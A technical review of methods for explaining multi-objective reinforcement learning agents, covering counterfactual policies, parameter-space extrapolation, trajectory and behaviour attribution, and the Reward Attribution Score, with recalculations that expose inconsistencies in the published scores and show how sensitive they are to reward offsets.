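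The planner repeats steps 2 to 4 for each objective. If no policy can improve on the current value, the explanation states that this objective is already at its best. If the improvement required in step 2 is very small, the rival can be almost identical to the original. Sukkerd and colleagues therefore suggest asking for a larger improvement but letting the planner fall short of it at a penalty, as long as the rival still does better than the original.

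In their example, a delivery robot rejects a route that is 5 minutes shorter because the expected number of collisions would be 0.4 higher. If the routes are otherwise equal, the robot's weights must make 0.4 collisions count at least as much as 5 minutes, so one collision counts for at least 12.5 minutes. An owner who would accept a collision to save 10 minutes can tell that the robot's weights differ from their own.

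Sukkerd and colleagues tested the explanations on 99 people recruited online, after excluding 7 for invalid answers. Each participant received a price list for travel time, collisions and intrusion into private areas, and judged in three scenarios whether the robot's route was the best at those prices. All participants saw the route and its expected results, and 50 of them also saw one to three alternative routes with their gains and losses.

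The odds of a correct answer were 3.8 times higher with the explanations (95 per cent confidence interval 2.03 to 7.12). Sukkerd and colleagues also describe participants who saw them as "3.8 times more likely to be correct", which confuses odds with probability. In their fitted model, when the robot's priorities matched the price list, a typical participant was right about 68 per cent of the time without explanations and 89 per cent with them. When the priorities did not match, the figures were about 44 and 75 per cent. The gain was therefore larger when the priorities did not match, which is when an owner most needs to notice a problem. Participants' confidence was also 0.42 points higher with explanations, on a scale from 0 to 4.

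However, the task suited the explanations. Participants had to decide whether a better route existed, and the explanations showed them candidate routes with the figures needed to evaluate each one. They could therefore find a better route by arithmetic, without understanding why the robot had chosen its own.

The method also needs a model of the environment and a list of all its states and actions, because the calculation has a variable for every state–action pair. HalfCheetah's states and actions (torques) are continuous, so the method would not apply to it without a coarse approximation.

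*Generating Explainable Counterfactual Policies through Temporal Logic Queries* (Lequen, Legrand-Lixon and Saulières, 2026) lets a user ask about a behaviour instead of a return. The user writes a request in a formal language for sequences of events, such as "eventually collect the treasure" or "always stay away from the cliffs". The program turns each request into a reward and adds another reward for acting as the original policy would. A multi-objective learning algorithm then produces several policies that depart from the original to different degrees.

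This works even if nobody knows the reward that shaped the original policy. But the trade-off is then between the old behaviour and the user's request. If the original objectives were speed and energy, the user would not learn from the comparison how much speed or energy the agent gives up for the treasure. Lequen and colleagues also restrict the method to environments without chance events.

Other work addresses the final choice of a policy. In *Estimating Objective Weights of Pareto-Optimal Policies for Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, Ikenaga and Arai (2024) treat this choice as separate from finding the Pareto-optimal policies, and estimate those policies' objective weights. Tamura and Arai have proposed a mismatch measure for choosing a policy.

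### Moving along the front by changing the network

The methods so far treat each policy as a separate item. In *Interpretability by Design for Efficient Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Xia, Wang and Herrmann (2025) look for a continuous path between policies. Their algorithm, LLE-MORL, works on the *parameters* of a policy's neural network, the numbers that training adjusts.

It first trains a base policy with parameters θ under one setting of the preference weights. It then trains this policy a little longer under slightly different weights, which gives new parameters θ′. The difference Δθ = θ′ − θ is a direction in the space of all possible parameters. The algorithm follows it by computing

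θ(α) = θ + αΔθ

for a range of values of α. At α = 0 this is the base policy and at α = 1 the retrained one. Other values produce new policies without any training. With d objectives, the algorithm uses d − 1 such directions from each base policy. It then discards dominated policies and briefly trains the rest.

Suppose the base policy is B from the HalfCheetah example, with returns of 2,000 for speed and 2,000 for energy, and brief retraining towards speed changes these to 2,100 and 1,900. A small step along Δθ then trades energy return for speed return at a rate of about one to one. Δθ can be used to adjust the trade-off, but it doesn't show what any single parameter does, or whether the robot gains speed by taking longer strides or quicker ones.

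We also can't assume that a direction computed for one network will have the same effect on another, even if the two networks have similar returns. In a test with a simulated swimmer, Xia and colleagues trained two policies independently under different weights, then briefly retrained the first under the second's weights. The first policy's returns moved close to the second's, but its parameters changed little. Networks with similar returns can therefore have very different parameters.

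The best evidence that these straight lines stay near the front is the policies' returns before the final training. On a two-objective version of Hopper, the policies had a hypervolume of 476,000 at that stage, compared with 375,000 for the best of four rival algorithms. The final training raised it only to 487,000. The results were similar on the swimmer and a four-legged robot. These figures measure the quality of the policies, and Xia and colleagues did not test whether the directions help anyone understand the policies.

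Linear extrapolation becomes unreliable over long steps. In the example, extending the one-to-one rate to α = 4 predicts returns of 2,400 for speed and 1,600 for energy. But policy C, which is on the front, has an energy return of only 1,500 at that speed, so the prediction is 100 units higher than any policy can achieve. Xia and colleagues prove an upper bound on the distance between the extrapolated policies and the front. With two objectives, the bound is proportional to |α| + α², so it is six times as large at α = 3 as at α = 1. The actual distance can be smaller than the bound. At α = 1 it is zero, because the line passes exactly through the retrained policy, which the proof assumes is on the front.

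The proof also assumes that the front is smooth and that nearby points on it correspond one-to-one to nearby parameters, which training does not guarantee. In one of Xia and colleagues' examples, brief retraining made the policy jump to a different branch of solutions, and the line produced two separate pieces, one well below the front. If a robot switched from short strides to leaps in such a jump, the user would learn nothing about the leaping policies from a direction computed among the striding ones.

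### Several differences at once

Comparing policies shows the user what returns another policy would give. But two policies may differ in stride, posture and timing at once, and their returns do not show which of these differences caused the change in speed or energy use.

Even when two policies earn similar returns, comparing them does not show which behaviour produces those returns. The upright Hopper policy earns roughly the same returns as the lunging one, but lunges could still produce most of the lunging policy's forward movement. To test whether a behaviour produces a policy's returns, an experimenter would have to change that behaviour, or the training examples of it, and keep everything else as similar as possible.

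## How does removing training trajectories explain an agent's decisions?

An experimenter can delete some of the recorded trajectories used to train an offline agent, train a new policy on the rest and see what changes. This is a form of *leave-one-out*, which measures an item's importance by retraining without it. Deshmukh, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023) used it in *Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories* to explain individual decisions of agents with a single reward.

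They work with *trajectories*, recorded sequences of observations, actions and rewards. Ideally, they would find the smallest set of trajectories whose removal changes the agent's action in the state in question. But even their smallest dataset, 60 trajectories from a grid world, has about 10¹⁸ possible sets, and testing each would require a separate training run. So they group similar trajectories and remove one group at a time, which takes ten runs.

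### From recordings to a responsible cluster

The method has five steps:

1. **Encode the trajectories.** A neural network similar to a decision transformer reads each trajectory and outputs a list of numbers for every observation, action and reward. The average of these lists is the trajectory's *embedding*. Similar trajectories should have similar embeddings.
2. **Cluster them.** An algorithm called X-means groups nearby embeddings and chooses the number of clusters itself.
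3. **Summarise the dataset.** The program adds up all the embeddings, divides by a constant and converts the result into positive numbers that sum to one. It repeats this for the dataset without each cluster.
4. **Retrain.** The *full-data policy* learns from all the trajectories. For each cluster, a *complementary policy* learns from everything else, with the same algorithm, starting parameters and settings.
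5. **Choose a cluster.** In the state in question, the program finds the complementary policies whose actions differ most from the full-data policy's action. Among their clusters, it picks the one whose removal changed the dataset summary least.

Suppose a policy trained on all the data moves right in some cell of a grid. The policy trained without cluster A also moves right, but the one trained without B moves up and the one trained without C moves down. If up and down count as equally different from right, B and C are the candidates. If removing B changes the dataset summary by 0.20 and removing C changes it by 0.05, the program attributes the decision to C. It then shows the user a few trajectories from C that resemble the current situation.

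The last comparison replaces the search for the smallest set. Because the summary is built from a sum, removing a few trajectories usually changes it less than removing many similar ones, so the method tends to favour small clusters when removing different clusters changes the action equally.

Exact ties almost never occur with HalfCheetah's continuous torques, so a single policy almost always has the most different action. If the program follows step 5 literally, the dataset summaries then rarely affect the choice.

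### Measuring the effect of a removal

Deshmukh and colleagues compare the policies using four measures. Let π be the full-data policy, πⱼ the complementary policy for cluster j, and Q the full-data agent's action values.

- The *initial state value* is the long-term return that a trained agent expects at the start of an episode. It is an estimate, so it can rise without any improvement in the agent's actual score.
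- The *action-value difference* is the average of |Q(s, π(s)) − Q(s, πⱼ(s))| over states. It measures how much the full-data agent's own estimates change if it takes the complementary policy's action instead of its own.
- The *action contrast* is the share of states in which the two policies choose different actions. For torques, it is the average squared difference between them.
- The *Wasserstein distance* compares two dataset summaries. It is the least work needed to turn one list into the other, where work is the amount moved times the distance it travels. If neighbouring entries are one unit apart, turning (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) into (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) means moving 0.1 by two places, so the distance is 0.2.

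This version of the Wasserstein distance depends on the order of the entries. If the first and third entries in the example were neighbours, the distance would be 0.1. The entries of an embedding have no natural order, but rearranging them could change how the clusters rank. Deshmukh and colleagues rescale the distances so that the largest in each environment is 1.

### What changed in the grid world

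The grid-world agent earns 1 for reaching a goal, and loses 1 for falling into lava and 0.1 for any other move. Removing a cluster of training trajectories changed the agent's action in 2 to 14 per cent of states, depending on the cluster. Removing a cluster of trajectories through the middle of the grid lowered the initial state value the most, from 0.306 to 0.286. The method attributed 37.5 per cent of decisions to this cluster.

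It attributed another 50 per cent to a cluster whose removal lowered the value by only 0.0015. That cluster also had the smallest data distance of all ten. The published shares are all multiples of one eighth, so they may come from as few as eight decisions.

In one example, the agent moved right from cell (1, 1), and the explanation included a trajectory that never came near that cell. Deshmukh and colleagues conclude that distant experience can influence a decision. This is plausible, because a trajectory that reaches a distant goal can raise the value of every route to it. But they removed whole clusters of trajectories, and the explanation also included one that passed through (1, 1), so the experiment doesn't show which of the two changed the action.

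### Responsible for decisions, but not for performance

Seaquest is an Atari game in which a submarine shoots enemies and has to surface for oxygen. Deshmukh and colleagues cut 717 recordings into 30-step pieces and grouped these into eight clusters. The table lists the clusters in order of data distance.

| Removed cluster | Initial state value | States with a different action | Data distance | Share of decisions attributed |
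|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.0 | – | – | – |
| 5 | 87.3 | 92.5% | 0.20 | 31% |
| 7 | 89.2 | 92.5% | 0.31 | 26% |
| 0 | 50.9 | 92.5% | 0.48 | 11% |
| 4 | 58.2 | 89.9% | 0.55 | 10% |
| 6 | 70.9 | 92.4% | 0.70 | 10% |
| 3 | 3.0 | 94.0% | 0.90 | 3% |
| 1 | 57.6 | 89.8% | 0.95 | 5% |
| 2 | 66.7 | 92.3% | 1.00 | 4% |

Removing cluster 3 cut the initial state value by more than 96 per cent, yet the method attributed fewer decisions to this cluster than to any other. Clusters 5 and 7 together account for more than half the decisions, although removing either one raised the value slightly. Cluster 5 consists of collisions that destroy the submarine, and an agent could plausibly do well without those examples. The attribution shares follow the data distance much more closely than the value.

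The action contrasts are also open to doubt. Seaquest has 18 possible actions, so two players choosing at random would differ in about 94 per cent of states, and the complementary policies differ from the full-data policy almost as often, whichever cluster is missing. A useful control would be to remove the same number of segments at random, or to retrain on all the data with different random choices. If the actions changed just as often, the contrast would reveal little about the missing behaviour.

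Deshmukh and colleagues state that the policy trained on all the data matches or exceeds the others on initial state value in all three main environments. But their figures show higher values when cluster 5 or 7 is removed in Seaquest, and when any one of three of the ten clusters is removed in HalfCheetah. In HalfCheetah, the value rose from 131.5 with all the data to 138.8 without a cluster in which the robot runs with its head down. It fell by 36 per cent, to 83.6, without the cluster of forward strides. They give these figures without a measure of variation between runs, so the small rises may be noise, though the large fall is less likely to be.

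They also report a high correlation between action contrast and action-value difference, which they take as support for the method. The correlation across clusters, calculated from their published figures, is 0.99 for HalfCheetah but only 0.45 for Seaquest, where it becomes negative if cluster 3 is left out. Even a high correlation would be weak evidence, because the full-data agent has learned to choose actions it values highly. It will therefore tend to give lower values to very different actions, whatever made the other policy choose them.

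To test whether the attributions depend on the learning algorithm, Deshmukh and colleagues trained new Seaquest agents with a second algorithm, Discrete BCQ. Clusters 5 and 7 again received the largest shares, 32 and 24 per cent. This agreement is limited evidence that the attributions don't depend on the algorithm, because both tests used the same clusters and therefore had the same data distances. The eight action contrasts in the two published tables are also identical to four decimal places, which is very unlikely with different algorithms and suggests a copying error.

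The effects on value did change with the second algorithm. Every removal lowered the initial state value, by 12 per cent for cluster 5 and 19 per cent for cluster 7. Removing cluster 3 lowered it by 19 per cent, whereas with the first algorithm it had reduced the value almost to zero. How much a behaviour matters to performance seems to depend on the algorithm that learns from it.

### Do people pick the same trajectories?

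Ten people who knew the grid world well took part in a study with two tasks. In one, they chose the trajectory that best explained an action. The options included trajectories to which the method attributed the action, a random one and one from a different cluster. Participants chose an attributed trajectory 70 per cent of the time. In the other, they marked every trajectory they thought relevant. Nine participants marked one of the two attributed trajectories, but participants marked the other about as often as a random one.

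The second task included two attributed trajectories and two others. If the first task had the same mix, guessing would have given 50 per cent, so 70 per cent from ten people would be a modest result.

It is also unclear what result would have counted against the method. Deshmukh and colleagues treat the 70 per cent as a sign that human understanding matches the real influences on the agent, and the remaining 30 per cent as a sign that people misjudge those influences and need the method's help. Both readings assume that the attributions are correct, which a test would have to establish. Deshmukh and colleagues acknowledge that the field has no established benchmark for this.

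### Two replications

Two groups repeated the work in 2024. Abdel Sadek, Nulli and colleagues (2024), in *'Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories'*, tested the original claims one by one in five environments. Four came from the original work (the grid world, Seaquest, HalfCheetah and the Atari game Breakout), and they added Q*Bert, another Atari game.

The first claim was that training on fewer trajectories lowers the initial state value. In the grid world, removing the cluster to which the method most often attributed decisions lowered the value from 0.307 to 0.287, a drop close to the largest in the original study. In Q*Bert, however, removing one cluster raised the value from 1.075 to 1.118, and removing another raised it to 1.104. In HalfCheetah, seven of the ten removals raised it.

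Seven rises out of ten would not be surprising even if removals had no effect. All ten comparisons also use the same full-data policy, so if that policy happened to train badly, many removals would look beneficial. Some clusters may really have been harmful, but counting the rises cannot identify them.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues found partial support for the claims about value, recognisable patterns within clusters and the influence of distant trajectories. They also ran a study with 20 people and could not support the claim that people correctly identify the trajectories behind a decision.

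Feng, Bot and colleagues (2024) were more positive in *Reproducibility Study of "Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories"*, concluding that their results affirm the method's effectiveness. They repeated the experiments in the grid world, Seaquest and HalfCheetah, tried other ways of clustering the trajectories, and ranked the trajectories within each cluster. Their human study, which was larger than the original, suggested that people find the explanations harder to interpret in more complex environments.

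The two verdicts conflict less than they seem to. Abdel Sadek and colleagues counted a rise in the initial state value against one of the original claims. But the method chooses a cluster using only the actions and the data distances, so it can work as described even if some removals raise that value. The groups are also close on human understanding, since neither gives much reason to expect that a user could follow an explanation of a HalfCheetah torque as easily as one of a move on a grid.

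Only the grid-world code was available from the original project, so Feng and colleagues wrote their own for Seaquest and HalfCheetah. Agreement in those environments is more informative because a programming mistake in the original is less likely to have carried over. But a successful replication doesn't prove that the chosen cluster caused the decision. A researcher could test that by planting a behaviour in the data that is known to determine a particular action, then checking whether the method finds it.

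The method also needs a fixed dataset. An agent that learns by acting collects its own data, so deleting an early experience could change what it tries afterwards. Deshmukh and colleagues left this case to future work, and *A Snapshot of Influence* (2025) introduces a data attribution framework for it.

### From trajectories to behaviours

A long recording may show a robot falling, getting up and then sprinting. Attributing an action to the whole recording doesn't tell the user which part mattered. *Behaviour Discovery and Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Rishav, Nath and colleagues, 2025) therefore divides recordings into *behaviour segments*, short runs of consecutive steps that show one kind of behaviour.

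Rishav and colleagues label every time step, so a segment can begin and end whenever the behaviour changes. They present this as a break with methods that treat a trajectory as a single unit. That somewhat overstates the contrast, since Deshmukh and colleagues had already cut their HalfCheetah recordings into 25-step pieces. But those pieces have a fixed length, so they may start halfway through a leap.

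In their March 2025 preprint, an encoder reads a sequence of states and actions, without the rewards. At each step it summarises what has happened so far as a list of numbers and replaces this list with the nearest entry in a *codebook*, a fixed-size collection of such lists learned during training. A second network, the decoder, predicts the following states from these entries. Training therefore favours entries that help predict the robot's movement. For HalfCheetah, the codebook has 128 entries.

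The entries are too fine to serve as behaviours, because small variations in one movement can receive different codes. Rishav and colleagues therefore draw a graph in which each entry is a point. The connection between entries i and j has the weight

wᵢⱼ = (frequency with which j follows i) + λ‖cᵢ − cⱼ‖²

where cᵢ and cⱼ are the two lists and λ sets the balance between the terms. An algorithm called spectral clustering then cuts the graph where the connections are weak, and each part that remains is a behaviour.

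The printed formula doesn't fit its stated purpose. Rishav and colleagues want to group similar entries, but the second term grows as entries become less alike, so it strengthens the connection between dissimilar ones. A term that shrinks with distance would do what they describe. Either the printed formula contains a mistake, or the clusters depend less on similarity than the explanation suggests.

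To attribute an action, the method trains one policy on all the data and a separate behavioural-cloning model on the segments of each behaviour. It never retrains the agent with a cluster of segments removed. In a given state, each cloning model predicts an action, and the method attributes the policy's action to the behaviour whose model gives the closest prediction. Suppose a policy sets two torques to 0.8 and −0.2. A model trained on leaps predicts 0.7 and −0.1, and one trained on short strides predicts 0.2 and 0.3. The mean squared errors are 0.01 and 0.305, so the method attributes the action to leaping.

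This comparison shows how closely each model's proposed action resembles the agent's. Deshmukh and colleagues instead ask whether the agent would act differently without certain examples. The answer can be no even when the resemblance is close, because the agent might have learned the same torques from fast strides. The comparison also credits the closest model even when no proposal is close to the agent's action. A model trained only on the first moments of an episode has to propose an action for a robot in mid-air, although its training data includes no such situation.

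Many of the discovered behaviours are easy to recognise. For HalfCheetah, Rishav and colleagues name ten, including preparing to jump with the hind legs, leaping while accelerating, leaping while decelerating, and falling with recovery. In Seaquest, they find separate clusters for moving left, moving right, diving and refilling oxygen. But three of the ten Seaquest clusters have the same label, "exploration variety", and a fourth is a "transition stage". A user would learn little from being told that an action came from one of these four clusters.

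*Know your Trajectory* (2025) likewise notes that the clusters of Deshmukh and colleagues can be hard to interpret. Rishav and colleagues address this partly by tuning λ until the clusters make sense to people. This is reasonable for a tool meant to explain, but the clusters' readability is therefore not independent evidence that the method has found the agent's real behaviours.

The preprint supports its attributions mainly with examples. In the final version, Rishav and colleagues compare the method with trajectory-level baselines in four offline environments. They report that it does better on human preference, cluster coherence and fidelity, which is how faithfully an explanation reflects the agent. The preference result suggests that people like shorter, more specific explanations, but it doesn't show that they understand the agent better.

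Leaving out the rewards makes the clusters reflect movement, so two identical leaps get the same label even if one recording adds a constant to the energy reward. But the attribution then doesn't show how a leap affects the speed and energy returns. To measure that, Rajapakse and colleagues again remove clusters, retrain, and compare the returns on each objective.

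## How is the Reward Attribution Score computed?

The TREX framework starts from a trained expert policy. Smaller policies learn to imitate recordings of it, and the score measures how their returns change when one kind of behaviour is missing from the recordings. Rajapakse and colleagues applied the method to three simulated robots: HalfCheetah, Ant and Swimmer. Swimmer is a jointed robot that wriggles forward through a fluid, and its objectives, like HalfCheetah's, are speed and energy saving. The researchers repeated the procedure for each robot with preference weights of (0.25, 0.75), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.75, 0.25).

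### From the expert to the retrained policies

The procedure has five steps:

1. The expert policy plays 25 episodes of up to 500 steps, with 5 per cent of its actions chosen at random.
2. The program cuts the episodes into behaviour segments of 20 steps, each of which overlaps the next by 5.
3. The expert's own transformer network turns every segment into an embedding, and an algorithm called k-means sorts the embeddings into clusters.
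4. A small decision transformer, the full-data policy, learns from all the segments. For each cluster, a complementary policy of the same design learns from the segments outside that cluster.
5. The researchers run all these policies and compare their returns on each objective.

Deshmukh and colleagues also cluster and retrain, but they delete part of the data the agent learned from, whereas TREX deletes recordings of an already trained expert. The expert never changes, and the results describe the small policies that imitate it. TREX can therefore be used when nobody has kept the expert's training data.

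A full episode yields 33 overlapping segments, so 25 episodes yield 825, which is a small dataset for a neural network. By comparison, each dataset in Zhu and colleagues' benchmark contains 50,000 episodes.

Because neighbouring segments overlap, deleting a cluster doesn't delete all of its steps. A segment that covers steps 31 to 50 shares steps 31 to 35 with the segment before it and steps 46 to 50 with the one after. If both neighbours belong to other clusters, half of the deleted segment's steps remain in the data. If a behaviour lasts for many consecutive segments, only its first five and last five steps remain. Removal is therefore more thorough for a steady gait than for a brief stumble, and the score may understate the influence of short behaviours.

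The embeddings may also reflect more than the robot's movement. In Zhu and colleagues' design, the transformer reads the last 20 steps, and its inputs include the return still to come on each objective, which shrinks as the episode goes on. If the embeddings encode this return, two identical strides could end up in different clusters because one came early in the episode and the other late.

K-means places a chosen number of centres among the embeddings. It then assigns each segment to the nearest centre and moves each centre to the average of its segments, repeating these two steps until the groups stop changing. Rajapakse and colleagues choose the number of clusters that gives the highest average silhouette score. This gave six clusters for HalfCheetah at (0.75, 0.25) and for Swimmer at (0.25, 0.75), and three in every other case. They acknowledge that a cluster can still mix several behaviours,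 and one Ant cluster visibly contains two or more separate groups. Clusters are numbered separately at each setting, so cluster 0 at one setting need not correspond to cluster 0 at another.

The published tables required 42 trained policies, 9 full-data and 33 complementary. Rajapakse and colleagues use small networks to reduce the computation needed. The full-data policy is the control because it differs from the complementary policies only in its data and in the randomness of training.

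During training, the program saves several versions of each policy, called checkpoints, and the researchers keep the one with the highest weighted return. This is a sensible way to pick a good policy, but checkpoints with similar weighted returns can balance the objectives differently. In the earlier HalfCheetah example, policies B and C have weighted returns of 2,000 and 1,950 at equal weights, although C's speed return is 20 per cent higher and its energy return 25 per cent lower. An error of a little over 50 units in measuring the weighted returns could lead the researchers to select C instead of B, which alone would produce a score of 0.225.

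### From returns to a score

Let R₁ and R₂ be the full-data policy's returns, and R₁ᶜ and R₂ᶜ the returns of the policy trained without cluster c. The relative deviation on objective i is

ΔRᵢ = (Rᵢ − Rᵢᶜ) / Rᵢ

With positive returns, a deviation of 0.2 means that the return fell by 20 per cent when the cluster was missing, and −0.2 means that it rose by 20 per cent. Rajapakse and colleagues combine the two deviations in two ways. The *total deviation* is their Euclidean norm, the length of an arrow with these two numbers as its coordinates:

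ΔR(c) = √(ΔR₁² + ΔR₂²)

The Reward Attribution Score is the absolute difference between the weighted deviations:

RAS(c) = |w₁ΔR₁ − w₂ΔR₂|

The printed equation has ΔR₁ in both terms, which is evidently a mistake. As written, it would give every cluster a score of zero at equal weights, but the published scores at equal weights go up to 0.488.

That highest score belongs to cluster 0 of HalfCheetah. The full-data policy's returns were 1,781.2 for speed and 2,128.9 for energy. Without cluster 0 they were 2,386.6 and 1,813.1. The deviations are

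ΔR₁ = (1,781.2 − 2,386.6) / 1,781.2 = −0.340

ΔR₂ = (2,128.9 − 1,813.1) / 2,128.9 = 0.148

so the retrained robot was 34 per cent better on speed and 15 per cent worse on energy. The total deviation is √(0.340² + 0.148²) = 0.371, as published. The score should be |0.5 × (−0.340) − 0.5 × 0.148| = 0.244, exactly half the published 0.488.

These numbers also depend on using the full-data policy as the baseline. The expert's speed return at this setting was 1,975.2. Measured against that return, the same complementary policy would have a speed deviation of −0.208 instead of −0.340.

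### Which formula produced the published scores?

Recalculating all 33 scores from the published returns shows that Rajapakse and colleagues' tables do not follow a single formula.

| Scores | Number | Formula that reproduces them to three decimals |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 12 | Difference between the deviations, without weights |
| Swimmer | 12 | Difference between the weighted deviations |
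| Ant, except the two below | 7 | Difference between the weighted deviations |
| Ant at (0.5, 0.5), clusters 1 and 2 | 2 | The weighted difference, but with weights of 0.25 and 0.75 |

The HalfCheetah mismatch is visible without the returns. The weights are non-negative and sum to one, so the weighted score cannot exceed the total deviation, yet the published score does in nine of the 12 HalfCheetah rows. The deviations and total deviations are correct in all three tables, so the discrepancy arises only in the last step of the calculation.

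Within HalfCheetah, including the missing weights doesn't change which cluster ranks first at any setting, but it almost eliminates the lead at (0.75, 0.25). There, the published scores are 0.052 for cluster 3 and 0.028 for cluster 5. With the weights, both scores round to 0.016.

Comparisons between robots change more. In the published results, HalfCheetah's highest score is 0.488, above Ant's 0.418 and Swimmer's 0.363. With the weighted formula throughout, HalfCheetah's highest score is 0.244, the lowest of the three.

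The scores of the two misweighted Ant clusters should be 0.016 instead of 0.009 and 0.066 instead of 0.053. Cluster 2 has the highest score either way. But if the same wrong weights had also been used for cluster 0, its score would have been 0.064 instead of 0.004, and it would have ranked first.

### What the score leaves out

Taking the absolute value removes the sign. In HalfCheetah at equal weights, the policy trained without cluster 0 was faster and used more energy, while the one trained without cluster 2 was slower and used less. The published scores for these clusters, 0.488 and 0.394, don't show that removing them had opposite effects.

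Subtracting one deviation from the other adds their sizes if they have opposite signs. If they have the same sign, they partly cancel, but the remainder can still be large. The four invented cases below all have a score of 0.2 at equal weights.

| Speed deviation | Energy deviation | Change in returns | Total deviation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | Speed falls, energy stays the same | 0.40 | 0.2 |
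| 0.2 | −0.2 | Speed falls, energy rises | 0.28 | 0.2 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | Both fall | 0.63 | 0.2 |
| −0.4 | 0 | Speed rises, energy stays the same | 0.40 | 0.2 |

Only the second case has opposing changes. The third case occurs in the published results. In Ant at (0.25, 0.75), removing cluster 0 lowered both returns, by 14.8 and 60.6 per cent, yet the score of 0.418 is the highest in the Ant table.

The reverse case also occurs in Ant, at equal weights. Removing a different cluster 0 lowered the returns by 13.9 and 13.2 per cent, giving it the largest total deviation at that setting, 0.192, but the lowest score, 0.004. Rajapakse and colleagues note that the two measures can disagree in this way when both returns fall. Readers therefore need the total deviation to see that such a cluster mattered.

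The weights make the score harder to interpret. Without them, as in the HalfCheetah table, the score is zero exactly when both returns change by the same percentage. The ratio between the returns then stays the same, so a score of zero reasonably means that the balance did not change. When the weights are included, losing a share d of both returns gives a score of |w₁ − w₂| × d. With weights of (0.25, 0.75), a policy that loses 40 per cent of both returns scores 0.2, although the ratio has not changed.

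The weighted score can also be close to zero when the ratio changes. In Ant with weights (0.25, 0.75), removing cluster 1 lowered the returns by 8.2 and 3.3 per cent. The weighted drops are 0.021 and 0.025, so the score is only 0.004. The two returns fell by nearly the same absolute amount, 75 and 78 units. This may be because both rewards in Zhu and colleagues' version of Ant include the same torque penalty, so a robot that pushed harder without travelling further would lose equally on both.

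The weights express what the user cares about, but the score uses them differently from the user's weighted return. It applies them to percentages rather than units of return, and it subtracts the weighted terms rather than adding them. For HalfCheetah at equal weights, removing cluster 0 raised the weighted return from 1,955 to 2,100, so the policy improved by the user's own criterion. If the changes in both objectives' returns had been reversed, the weighted return would have fallen, but the score would have been the same.

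Percentages are also asymmetric for gains and losses. A fall from 200 to 100 is a deviation of 0.5, but a rise from 100 to 200 is a deviation of −1. As long as returns are positive, a loss can contribute at most 1 before weighting, while a gain has no upper limit. Removing a behaviour that lowered an objective's return can therefore produce a large score more easily than removing one that raised it.

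### The zero point of a reward

Multiplying a reward by a positive number does not change the relative deviation, because the factor is in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels. For example, speed in kilometres per hour gives the same score as speed in metres per second. Adding a constant to the reward at every step does change the relative deviation, as the two versions of HalfCheetah's energy reward showed, because it changes the return that the difference is divided by.

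Swimmer is an extreme case. Zhu and colleagues define its energy reward as

energy reward = 0.3 − 0.15 × (a₁² + a₂²)

where a₁ and a₂ are the two torques. *Momba* (2026) gives the same formula. Over 500 steps the constant adds up to 150, which is the return of a robot that doesn't move its joints at all. Rajapakse and colleagues' results fit this definition, since their highest energy return for Swimmer is 149.4.

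The constant in the energy reward has no physical meaning. These tasks come from *Prediction-Guided Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Robot Control* (Xu, Tian and colleagues, 2020). *PA2D-MORL* (2026), which also uses them, describes the constant as a shift that moves the rewards into the positive range. Other versions omit it. For example, the documentation for the Farama Foundation's *MO-Swimmer* gives the second reward as the control cost alone.

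At equal weights, removing cluster 0 from the Swimmer data raised the energy return from 142.1 to 148.4, or by 4.5 per cent. For the same two policies, the energy cost, which is 150 minus the return, fell from 7.9 to 1.6, or by 80 per cent.

Without the constant, the returns would be −7.9 and −1.6, and the formula would give a deviation of (−7.9 + 1.6) / −7.9 = 0.80. A positive deviation normally means that the return fell, but here it rose. The sign is wrong because the formula divides by a negative number. Since the speed deviation is 0.681, the score would be |0.5 × 0.681 − 0.5 × 0.799| = 0.059. Dividing by the absolute value of the return corrects the sign and gives a score of 0.740. The published score is 0.363. Leaving out the constant doesn't change how the robots swim, but it cuts the score to about a sixth or, with the sign corrected, roughly doubles it.

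The choice of zero point can also change which cluster ranks first. The next table shows the six Swimmer clusters at (0.25, 0.75), where the full-data policy had an energy return of 147.9, so its energy cost was only 2.1. The last two columns are recalculated from the published returns.

| Removed cluster | Change in speed return | Change in energy return | Published score | Score without the constant | Score relative to the range |
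|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +3.5 | −0.04 | 0.013 | 0.028 | 0.005 |
| 1 | +15.8 | −1.1 | 0.062 | **0.449** | **0.033** |
| 2 | −10.7 | −0.6 | 0.035 | 0.190 | 0.008 |
| 3 | −19.5 | +0.3 | **0.071** | 0.160 | 0.029 |
| 4 | +14.4 | −0.9 | 0.056 | 0.371 | 0.029 |
| 5 | −18.7 | +0.4 | 0.069 | 0.203 | 0.029 |

Cluster 3 has the highest published score. Without the constant, cluster 1 comes first, whether or not the sign error is corrected. If the sign error is also corrected, cluster 3 drops to fifth place.

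Rajapakse and colleagues observe that removing any cluster hardly changed Swimmer's energy objective, and suggest that movement may use about the same energy in every behaviour. The constant is at least part of the reason. Removing cluster 1 raised energy use by 52 per cent, but their table lists this as a deviation of 0.007. However, energy use was only 2.1 to begin with, so calling the increase a large effect could be just as misleading.

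One remedy is to divide each change by the objective's plausible range of returns. The result would then be unaffected by adding a constant to every return, which alters neither the change nor the range, or by changing the units, which scales both equally. When preparing data for their networks, Zhu and colleagues similarly subtract an objective's lowest return in the dataset and divide by the gap between the lowest and the highest.

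The last column of the table applies this idea using the gap between the expert's highest and lowest returns over the three preference settings, which is 182 for speed and 76 for energy. All six scores are below 0.04, so none of these removals changed Swimmer's balance much compared with changing the weights. Cluster 1 comes first by a small margin, and clusters 3, 4 and 5 are nearly tied. For cluster 0 at equal weights, energy changes by 8 per cent of its range and speed by 38 per cent. This supports a milder version of Rajapakse and colleagues' observation, namely that energy responded less than speed.

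The researcher also has to choose which policies define the range. Adding more extreme weights would widen the range and lower every score. But the researcher can state this choice and apply it to all clusters, whereas the effect of a constant is hidden in the environment's code.

The constant in HalfCheetah's energy reward causes the same problem to a lesser degree. Removing cluster 0 at equal weights lowered the energy return by only 15 per cent, although it raised the torque penalty by 85 per cent, from 371 to 687. The 34 per cent gain in speed return would be 47 per cent without the bonus of 1 per step in the speed reward.

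### More than two objectives

Rajapakse and colleagues tested the score only on tasks with two objectives, and the formula compares exactly two deviations. Some standard tasks have three objectives, such as the version of Hopper in Xu and colleagues' collection, which rewards speed, jumping height and energy efficiency. We can extend the total deviation to three objectives by adding a third squared term, but there is no single way to extend the subtraction.

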